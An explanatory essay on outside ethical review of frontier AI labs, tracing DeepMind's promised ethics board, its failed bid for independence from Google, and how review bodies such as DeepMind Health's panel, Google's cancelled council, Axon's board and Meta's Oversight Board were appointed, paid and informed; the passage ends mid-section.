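# Outside ethical review at frontier AI labs, and why it is hard to sustain under competition

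## What outside ethical review of an AI lab means

Outside ethical review of an AI lab means that people who do not work for the lab judge its research, products or contracts, and that their judgement is an established part of how the lab runs. It mainly concerns frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2014 these companies and their owners have promised or set up ethics boards, advisory councils, public consultations, a trust that elects directors and a board committee that can stop a release.

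The definition excludes the staff committees that many labs run. It also excludes journalists, academics and campaigners, who may have considerable influence on a company but have no right to its documents or to a hearing. Company directors are harder to classify, because a director with no job at the company counts as an outsider under the definition but must by law act in the company's interest. How far directors can judge as outsiders depends on who appoints them and what the company's charter requires them to consider.

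### Neighbouring kinds of oversight

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers committees of employees as well as committees of outsiders. One of their examples is DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which is apparently internal. It played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Insiders have the advantage of knowing whom to ask and how the company works. But management can disband an internal committee when it likes, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

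Technical safety testing has a narrower aim. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or checks a lab's safety claims, might measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The result does not determine whether the lab should release the model. Technical tests also have no bearing on whether a lab should work for an army, as Google did when it worked with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven. The two activities can still support each other. An ethics board could commission an audit, or hire a red team (people who attack a system to find its faults), and take the findings to the directors.

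Government regulation has the state behind it, and a company cannot abolish its regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, prefers a body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that labs at first share models with this body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests before a lab could deploy it in the United States, which would turn outside review into something close to regulation.

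A version of outside review may arrive without the government. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, with no government oversight. The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

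### The hospital ethics committee as a comparison

The most familiar form of ethical review is the research ethics committee of a hospital or university. Americans call it an institutional review board, and a federal regulation known as the Common Rule sets its powers. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a federally funded study of human subjects generally cannot begin until the board has approved it and the institution has certified the approval to the funding agency.

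The board must include at least one member who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one with no job or family tie to the institution. Members sit out any review in which they have a conflict of interest. The board may approve a study, require changes or reject it, and if it rejects the study it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm to its subjects. Officials above the board may reject a study it has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't.

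An AI lab's reviewers lack the legal backing that a hospital's review board has. The Common Rule covers research that federal departments conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, and those departments support only institutions that have promised in writing to comply, so a hospital that ignored its board would put its grants at risk. A frontier lab pays for training largely with investors' money and its own revenue, and a company that sets up an ethics board voluntarily can usually close it. Google closed an outside council in 2019, one week after announcing it.

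Hospital and AI lab boards also need to review different effects. The Common Rule protects the people a researcher studies, and it instructs boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. At an AI lab, those effects are most of what needs review, because a language model may harm no one who takes part in its development but do a good deal of harm once millions of people use it. If a lab copied the hospital committee's rules exactly, its board would have a strong veto but would have to disregard these effects.

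An American review board can also be made up almost entirely of insiders. The rule requires only one unaffiliated member, and the hospital may employ everyone else. The board's power comes from the law rather than from its independence, and a reviewer can have a lot of either with very little of the other.

### What reviewers may have the power to do

The powers that a company can give to outsiders run roughly in this order, from weakest to strongest:

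1. Being consulted. The company asks outsiders what they think and owes them nothing further.
2. Giving advice. A standing group makes recommendations, and the company may decline them. An advisory council has this power and no more.
3. Giving advice that the company must answer publicly. The company can still refuse, but it has to print its reasons, and others can then judge them.
4. Delaying. The reviewer can make the company wait for a set time before it releases a model or signs a contract.
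5. Vetoing. The reviewer can stop the release altogether. OpenAI's safety committee has this power on paper, under terms that Delaware's attorney general secured in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.
6. Appointing directors. The reviewer chooses some or all of the people who govern the company and can replace its chief executive. Anthropic's trust has this power.

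Binding power, a reviewer's right to make a decision that the company must carry out, begins at the fourth step. The steps are only roughly in order, because the last two powers work on different timescales. A veto immediately affects a single decision. The right to appoint directors can affect everything the company does, but only through people who make up their own minds, and it may work too slowly to stop a release planned for next week.

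"Binding" decisions can also be weaker than they sound. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board whose authority rests on a contract cannot force the company to obey; the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. The contract may even let the directors override the board if they reach the same majority. Rights attached to a class of shares are more secure because company law itself lets the holder use them. Advisers without formal power can still publish their views or resign in protest, and if employees take their side and threaten to leave, a company short of skilled people has to listen.

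### Five design questions

How much power to give the board is one of several choices, which Schuett and colleagues group under five questions. The first is what the board should be responsible for. It could, for instance, help assess each model's risks before release. That adds a layer of defence, but the lab's own teams may check less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch the problems they miss, and a board that can take only a quick look will not catch those problems.

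The board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity under contract with it. A separate entity is less influenced by the company's incentives and can enforce the contract, but it takes longer to learn what is happening inside the company. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to bind themselves in this way.

Choosing a board's members raises questions of expertise, size and pay, and of how much time members should give. Full-time members could study individual cases closely and get to know the company, but few qualified people are free to work full time, and none of the external boards in the survey appeared to require it. Axon, which sells technology to the police, held two official meetings a year with its ethics board.

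The fourth question is how the board should make decisions and whether they bind the company. Binding decisions make the board more effective and the company's promise more believable, but they require the company to give up control that most companies would rather keep. Voting rules matter more than they appear to, because a board that needs a very large majority to act will often fail to act, and the effect depends on the default. A hospital study needs the board's approval, so it doesn't happen if the board cannot agree, whereas a lab's release goes ahead if the board has only a veto and cannot agree to use it.

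Finally, a review body needs money, information and access to experts. The company itself is the most likely source of money, but it can threaten to stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year. Meta weakens that threat by funding a trust several years in advance, though this means giving up the use of the money sooner.

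### The companies and their legal forms

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, for about $500 million on 26 January 2014. The deal reportedly required Google to create an ethics board, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. Two years later, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told The Guardian that the company had convened the board, which he called internal. Google still owns the company, now named Google DeepMind, which has no separate shareholders.

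OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors. In 2019 it needed billions for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited investors' returns. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at that point, slightly less than Microsoft, but special voting rights let it appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time.

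A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the 2022 sale of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors had a duty to accept, whatever they thought of him as an owner of a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors weigh such concerns. But it gives outsiders no role in the decision, and experts told Ortutay that such a company has wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society. OpenAI's terms are stricter on one point, because its directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

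Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains how the company added a trust to this structure. The trust holds a special class of shares whose only important use is to elect directors. Anthropic announced that the directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, with only one of its five classes of common stock for sale.

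### Why founders wanted outsiders at all

The stated reason was a fear about ownership. The founders expected AI to become powerful enough to affect everybody, while an ordinary company answers to its shareholders. In the post that announced the new nonprofit, OpenAI (2015) called it hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The post went on to call for a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Hassabis wrote in 2026 that the economic and philosophical questions AGI will raise "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.)

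Companies have other motives for such statements, such as attracting recruits and reassuring regulators. Still, the timing fits the stated fear fairly well, because companies tended to make these promises when the money came in. DeepMind made its promise when it was sold. OpenAI had no shareholders at first, and when it let investors in, it put them under a nonprofit's control. Anthropic created the trust's shares at the close of a funding round, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

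### Main bodies and promises, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Company | Body or promise |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google, DeepMind | Google buys DeepMind, reportedly on condition that it create an ethics board |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Founding as a nonprofit |
| January 2016 | DeepMind | Hassabis announces that the ethics board has convened |
| October 2017 | DeepMind | Research unit on ethics and society, with an outside philosopher as adviser |
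| June 2018 | Google | Published AI principles |
| 2019 | OpenAI | "Capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control |
| 2019 | Google | Outside advisory council, closed after a week |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Public account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation; safety committee may halt releases |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Directors appointed by the trust become a majority of the board |
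| July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Hassabis proposes a standards body for frontier models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Joint work on a standards body becomes public |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Filing to sell shares to the public |

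## The ethics board DeepMind was promised by Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they wanted a safeguard that didn't depend on trusting the new owner. An owner's good intentions may not survive a new chief executive, a change of strategy, or the discovery that a technology is worth far more than expected. Such a safeguard therefore has to bind the owner in advance and give someone else the power to enforce it.

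Much of what is publicly known about the attempt comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). At a launch event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said he had interviewed Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoken to about a hundred other people. He let Hassabis read and comment on the text but did not promise to change anything, and Hassabis disliked the chapter on his efforts to get DeepMind out of Google. The book is therefore not an authorised account, but Hassabis is its main source and has an obvious interest in how the events are portrayed.

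### The terms of the sale

Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, according to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book. Elon Musk had put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale. At a party in Los Angeles, he spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a call with Hassabis, telling him that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

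Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the highest, as far as he knew. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work. Mallaby considers computing power a bigger reason, since Google had it and Musk did not. Hassabis also doubted Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed as excited by 3D printing as by AI when they had dinner. The board was probably one of several reasons, but the founders did turn down a higher price for a deal that included it.

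DeepMind set two conditions for its sale, Android Authority reported in 2015. Hassabis said that Google had to form an internal ethics committee, and DeepMind refused to allow any use of its technology for weapons or military purposes. Tallinn had instead spoken of a neutral board. A 2014 profile in MIT Technology Review, which 9to5Google quoted, also described Hassabis setting up the board "inside Google". Google did not confirm the board's existence when it announced the purchase, and the public learned of it from a leak.

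Five years later, Hodson reported a stronger version of the promise in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. According to the article, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drew it up. The agreement would give a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. Hodson's source for this was one anonymous person familiar with the deal. A second source said that all three founders (Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg) sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

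If Hodson's sources were right, the board protected against Google much more than against DeepMind. Three of its members ran DeepMind, the company whose technology the board would control. Moving control from the parent company to the founders did little for people who worried about AGI regardless of who owned it.

The military ban applied immediately, but the clause on AGI would have no effect until AGI existed. Anyone who learned of a contract with an army could see that Google had broken the ban. Hodson does not say who would decide whether AGI existed, and people still disagree about what would count, so Google could have postponed the transfer of control for years by arguing about the definition.

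Enforcement was another difficulty. DeepMind was a party to the contract, but after the sale Google owned all of it, and a sole shareholder can ordinarily replace a company's directors. Unless the agreement gave enforcement rights to somebody else, DeepMind's directors would have had to sue their own parent company and stay in office until the case ended. Hodson describes a more practical source of power, the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers to Hassabis. Google would rather have them working at a semi-independent subsidiary than at Facebook or Apple.

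### One meeting at SpaceX

According to Mallaby, the promised board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Isaacson, Musk's biographer, separately describes a "safety council" that held its "first and only meeting" there, although his order of events puts it before May 2015. Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk left thinking the council was worthless. The two writers had access to opposite sides of the later quarrel, so their agreement that the board met only once, at SpaceX, is fairly good evidence that it did.

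Few, if any, of those who attended were neutral. Page and Schmidt represented Google, DeepMind's owner, and Hassabis ran the company under review. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop Google from buying it. He and Page had also argued bitterly in 2013 over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page accused Musk of favouring his own species, which Musk admitted.

In December 2015, Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among the donors. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. An email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook was spending.

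The charge of a double-cross rests on Mallaby's account and may overstate how much the meeting mattered. Musk wanted to keep Page from controlling AI well before August 2015, and he might have founded a rival even if he had heard nothing at SpaceX. Even so, the meeting exposed a problem with outside review. Reviewers can't judge a lab's plans unless the lab discloses them, and in 2015 many of the people who understood AI and had enough standing to challenge Page could also have started a competitor.

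A lab could reduce that risk by choosing reviewers from other fields or by making them promise not to compete. DeepMind seems to have moved towards choosing outsiders. In January 2017 a spokesperson told The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, but acknowledged that teaching them the subject took time.

### The years of secrecy

In January 2016, Hassabis told reporters that the ethics board was "progressing very well", that its purpose for now was to educate its members, and that nothing had happened yet that was worth announcing. This is hard to reconcile with an account that the board had met once, five months earlier, and broken down. There may have been two bodies, the group that met at SpaceX and a smaller panel under the Review Agreement with the founders on it. Or Hassabis may have been describing a failure as progress. Outsiders could not tell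 which, because DeepMind released no names, minutes or dates.

The Guardian asked about the board repeatedly over three years and got one answer on the record. It pointed out that Lucid.AI, a small Texas company, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly known. DeepMind did name the members of a separate panel for its health projects. When an interviewer asked Suleyman in 2016 what gave Google the right to choose the main board without oversight, he accepted the premise and replied that he had said exactly this to Page, according to Nature World News (2016).

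Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made a well-known case for this sort of oversight, defended DeepMind. He told The Guardian that a board meant for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly, and that he knew of no other small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. His argument is a reasonable defence of a slow start but a weaker one of withholding the members' names, which would not have revealed any research.

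Secrecy also weakened the safeguard. If the public doesn't know who sits on a board, it won't notice when a member resigns, and a member who objects publicly has to reveal that the board exists before explaining the objection. In an interview published in January 2023, nine years after the sale, Hassabis said he could neither confirm nor deny that the board existed because it was "all confidential". He said DeepMind's ethics arrangements had "evolved" into the ones it had at the time.

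### The talks on independence, 2015 to 2021

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Mallaby describes a plan for a nine-member governing board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google created in 2015) and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, neither company could win a vote without at least two independents, so the outcome of any dispute between the companies would depend on who had chosen the independents. But when the companies agreed, they would have six votes and could ignore the independents. The plan would have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would have done little about risks both companies were willing to take, such as releasing a model early to beat a competitor.

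The founders wanted to pair this board with a new legal form they called a "global interest company". Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal described it in 2021 as a structure like a nonprofit's. According to her sources, the founders believed that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. The new company was a more ambitious aim than an ethics board because it would have taken many decisions away from the owner instead of just reviewing them.

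Google had little reason to agree unless DeepMind could threaten to leave. In Mallaby's account, the founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including $1 billion pledged by Hoffman, whom Mallaby accuses of helping to double-cross Hassabis in 2015. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, up from £282 million two years earlier. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have covered between seven and eight years of losses, but the losses were growing quickly. Money alone would not have freed the company because Google owned the shares, but Hassabis and his researchers could threaten to leave and use the money to start a new one.

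The threat seems to have had some effect. Mallaby reports that the two sides reached a term sheet in 2018 with $15 billion of funding over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year and about four times what DeepMind had lost in 2017. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the binding contract, and usually either side can still withdraw. Olson gives a similar outline in an account of her own book, Next Big Idea Club's *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*. She says Hassabis spent years on the plan and got Google to agree that DeepMind could become something like a non-governmental organisation. Mallaby is the only source for the nine seats, the sums of money and Hoffman's pledge.

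Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. In 2014 DeepMind had been a research laboratory that taught programs to play Atari games, and Google could be flexible about its long-term future. A few years later, Google expected to build AI into nearly everything it sold. Giving up control of DeepMind would have meant depending on an outside organisation for the technology its business needed most. Google therefore became less willing to grant a safeguard as AI grew more powerful, even though this gave the founders more reason to want one.

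Events during the talks also showed that the parent company held control. In November 2018, Google took over DeepMind's health division. Hodson reported that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. A source close to the company told him that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson described Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser at the highest level. Page stepped down in December 2019 and Pichai took over his job too, before the founders had secured the structure they hoped for, which would not depend on who ran the parent company.

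DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that its talks with Google about independence were over. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's article on Olson's report, says Google argued that independence made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind. A DeepMind spokesperson said only that the two companies had explored different structures, and that DeepMind still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

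The founders spent six years trying to leave, which casts some doubt on whether the Review Agreement had put AGI securely under the Ethics Board's control. If it had, they would have had less reason to leave. Perhaps they also wanted control of everything DeepMind made before AGI. They may also have realised that the agreement would be hard to enforce against a company that owned DeepMind.

### What replaced the board

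Google responded in 2021 by placing DeepMind's future work under its own Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". In April 2023, DeepMind lost most of its remaining separation from Google when the company merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger a move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

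Two internal councils now do the work closest to what the founders had wanted from an ethics board. Google DeepMind has said that its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its executives Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems. The company's safety framework links what models can do to the safeguards they need. Its February 2025 version lists both councils among the bodies that may review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

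These councils probably look at more actual decisions than the Ethics Board ever did. Their members know the models and can ask the engineers who built them. Legg, a founder who reportedly sat on the original board, provides some continuity. But the members are employees, and Google can change the councils' powers or close them. The councils can help Google act carefully while it wants to, but they cannot provide the protection the founders had asked for in case it stopped wanting to.

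### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis later came to think that influence from inside was better than the safeguards he had sought. His argument, as Mallaby reports it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A governance board would fail at the crunch, when a decision mattered most.
2. Bright lines drawn early end up in the wrong place, because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop.
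3. Bargaining over safeguards against a partner's bad faith destroys the trust between the partners.
4. It is therefore better to stay inside the company, with a seat at the table, and influence its decisions.

The SpaceX meeting offers some support for the first premise. A board of busy, powerful people with interests of their own broke down at the first attempt, when very little was at stake. A crisis would be harder, because board members might have days to understand a system that the staff had worked on for years, while the owner controlled the computers and paid the staff. But DeepMind's board never faced a crisis, so its history is not evidence of how a better-designed board would perform in one. A board can also do some good without winning a final dispute, because managers who expect questions may drop a bad plan early. An insider would face the same crisis with fewer formal rights,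 and an owner willing to override a board that had a contract could also override an executive.

The AGI clause fits the premise about bright lines well. The founders tied control to the arrival of AGI, which set the line too late, because large language models were raising questions about misuse and safety long before anyone could agree that AGI had arrived.

The military ban is a different case, because it was clear and Google could have kept it. Hassabis had extracted the pledge when he joined, but by April 2025 it was "no more", according to Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Google's decision to abandon the ban shows that the founders had no means of holding Google to it. The decision does not show that the ban was a mistake, though one can argue that it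 was for other reasons, such as democracies' need for good AI for their defence.

The difficulty of drawing lines early is also an argument for having a board. If nobody could write the right rules in 2014, it made sense to appoint people who could judge each case as it came, as a hospital's ethics committee does. The difficulty is a reason to avoid fixed prohibitions, but not a reason to prefer an executive's judgement to an independent reviewer's.

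Hassabis's point about trust is plausible, and he speaks from long experience. Each new protection that DeepMind asked for implied that Google might misuse AI, and Pichai probably disliked hearing that for six years. But business partners regularly negotiate terms in case they fall out, and still work together. DeepMind's trouble may have come from timing. In 2013 the founders had other bidders and could ask for protections as a condition of the sale. After the sale, they were asking their owner to give back something it had paid for. This is a reason to settle such terms before taking the money, and to make them enforceable. Trust between Hassabis and Pichai is also of little use to everyone else, who would need some reason to trust both of them.

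Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the insider has real influence and will keep it. Some evidence supports this. The 2023 merger put Hassabis in charge of far more of Google's AI than he would have run at an independent DeepMind. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis had suggested that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hold an international AI safety conference and invite China. The conference took place at Bletchley Park in 2023. Mallaby also doubted that the world would be safer if Hassabis left for a professorship at Princeton. Somebody else, perhaps less worried, would take his place at Google.

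These examples concern Hassabis's influence on governments. Evidence that he restrained Google is harder to find, partly because, in Mallaby's description, he prefers to choose his moments and work behind the scenes. He may have stopped things that outsiders never heard about, but in the known test Google was not restrained. The military pledge lapsed while he was running the lab, and in April 2026 Google made a deal with the Pentagon. Several employees publicly resigned over the deal, including Alex Turner, who had tried to prevent it from inside. Mallaby concluded from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that the head of an AI lab does not "have much agency to deliver safety", and that governments have to impose standards on all the labs together. If he is right, neither a board nor influence inside the company could have done what DeepMind's founders hoped.

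In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote to staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its management as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google was months late with a major model at the time, but it did not link the change to the delay. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw the change as a further loss of DeepMind's influence within the company.

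The new position may suit Hassabis if his influence comes from his reputation and his access to Pichai and governments. But he has handed over day-to-day operations, so the position fits his argument less well if influence means a say in what Google releases and who it sells to. His successor may share his concerns but cannot inherit Hassabis's standing with Google's leaders or the personal loyalty of DeepMind's researchers.

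## Independence: who chooses, pays and informs the reviewers

In February 2016, a month after Hassabis said that DeepMind's ethics board had convened, the company announced a second review body, the Independent Review Panel. It examined DeepMind Health, the division that made software for British hospitals. DeepMind named all nine members, let them talk to the press and asked them to publish a report every year. The panel was much more open than the secret ethics board, but the company they reviewed had created both.

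A reviewer can be independent of a company in one respect and depend on it in another. Six parts of independence are worth checking separately:

- Appointment: who chooses the first reviewers and their successors.
- Removal: whether the company can dismiss a reviewer, or let a short term run out, because it dislikes a finding.
- Pay: who pays the reviewers and funds their inquiries, and whether the payer can stop.
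- Access to information: what the reviewers can see, and who decides.
- Freedom to publish: whether they need the company's consent to report what they find.
- Protection from being dissolved: whether the company can close the whole body.

A body could have all six and still do no more than give advice.

### Four review bodies

DeepMind Health's panel worked for about two and a half years. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it, and its members included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. Much of its work concerned Streams, a mobile app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, though DeepMind expected it might later.

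Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) presented the council as a complement to Google's internal procedures for applying its AI principles. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Google cancelled it on 4 April, before the first meeting.

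Axon, a police supplier rather than an AI lab, had an AI ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans to develop drones armed with Taser stun guns for use in schools, without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members publicly resigned, which effectively ended the board.

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longest and has the most power. It came out of a crisis over the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and over Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board's rulings on posts are binding. It also recommends policy changes, which Meta must answer but may decline. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75%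 of the recommendations in whole or in part, though "in part" could mean most of a recommendation or very little.

### Appointment and removal

DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman personally chose the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. In its first annual report (2017), the panel noted that none of them had worked with him before and many had never met him. Suleyman wrote in the same report that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical". He seems to have chosen in good faith, but the method depended on that, and the panel called it ad hoc and asked for a better one.

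The new arrangements a year later left DeepMind with formal control over appointments. According to the second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Members had first served for one year. The panel found that too short to understand the subject and proposed staggered three-year terms. It and DeepMind agreed on one-year appointments that could be extended to about three years. Annual renewal lets a company replace a reviewer without dismissing them, because it can wait for the appointment to end and choose someone else.

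Google cancelled its AI ethics council because of objections to the members it had chosen. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reports that complaints began at once about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Four days after the announcement, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti said he had declined his invitation, and a day later Google employees started a petition to remove James. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* reports that nearly 2,500 employees signed the petition, and cites her views on the environment, immigration and LGBTQ people. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

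Employees petitioned against James, who did not work for Google, because of her views, not because they expected her to be too lenient with the company. They argued that some views should disqualify a person from advising on technology that affects the people those views concern. Google (2019) had said that it wanted "a diverse set of perspectives", and the head of a conservative think tank arguably added to that diversity. But Google had picked all eight members itself, so it had nobody else to refer the complaint to, and each appointment looked like an endorsement. Dropping James would also have shown that a company could remove a reviewer whose opinions became inconvenient. An outside nominating committee might have picked her too, but Google could then have defended the process without defending her.

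Axon's directors appointed the first members of its board. Meta also picked many of its board's first members, according to a founding member's article in Just Security, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta's board now recruits its own members, who serve three-year terms, renewable twice. This reduces Meta's influence with every departure, but it can also preserve the habits of the people Meta first chose. The founding member wants the board to have fewer lawyers, more people from outside Europe and North America, and more ordinary users.

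### Pay and budgets

The health panel's members worked unpaid at first, "as a marker of independence". After a year they changed their minds, because members without an employer willing to donate their time could not do as much as the job needed, and some were losing money by serving. The panel considered asking a charitable foundation to pay, but people might question why a third party should save DeepMind money. Payments to a charity of each member's choice would have limited the panel to people who could afford to work for nothing. The members preferred a direct payment from DeepMind, tied to fixed terms and a more independent method of appointment. They got the payment, £6,157 a year, but DeepMind kept the final say over appointments.

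Money for investigations probably mattered more. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, and the panel could hire anyone without approval. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference. That was generous, but the panel had to go to the company under review for more money. A company unhappy with a finding could have held the panel to its budget without breaking any promise.

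Futurism reported that Google's council was unpaid. Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 with the usual two meetings, and covered travel. These sums are modest for senior professionals and don't seem to have bought much loyalty, since nine members gave them up.

Meta pays far more, through the trust that it funds in advance and a separate company that the trust finances. But Meta appoints the trustees and is the trust's only contributor. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, has acknowledged this as a flaw. He said in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that if the board were starting today, several companies would pay into it.

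### Access to information

The health panel's hardest case began before the panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test Streams. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and the trust and DeepMind replaced their contract that November. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, opened an investigation.

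While the regulator investigated, the panel commissioned its own legal opinion from Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve. DeepMind showed him the unredacted contracts and answered his questions. He concluded that DeepMind was a data processor, which handles personal data on a controller's instructions, rather than a data controller, which decides how the data is used and carries the main legal duties. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached confidence. The panel then treated any remaining problem as a matter for the hospital and declined to comment on it.

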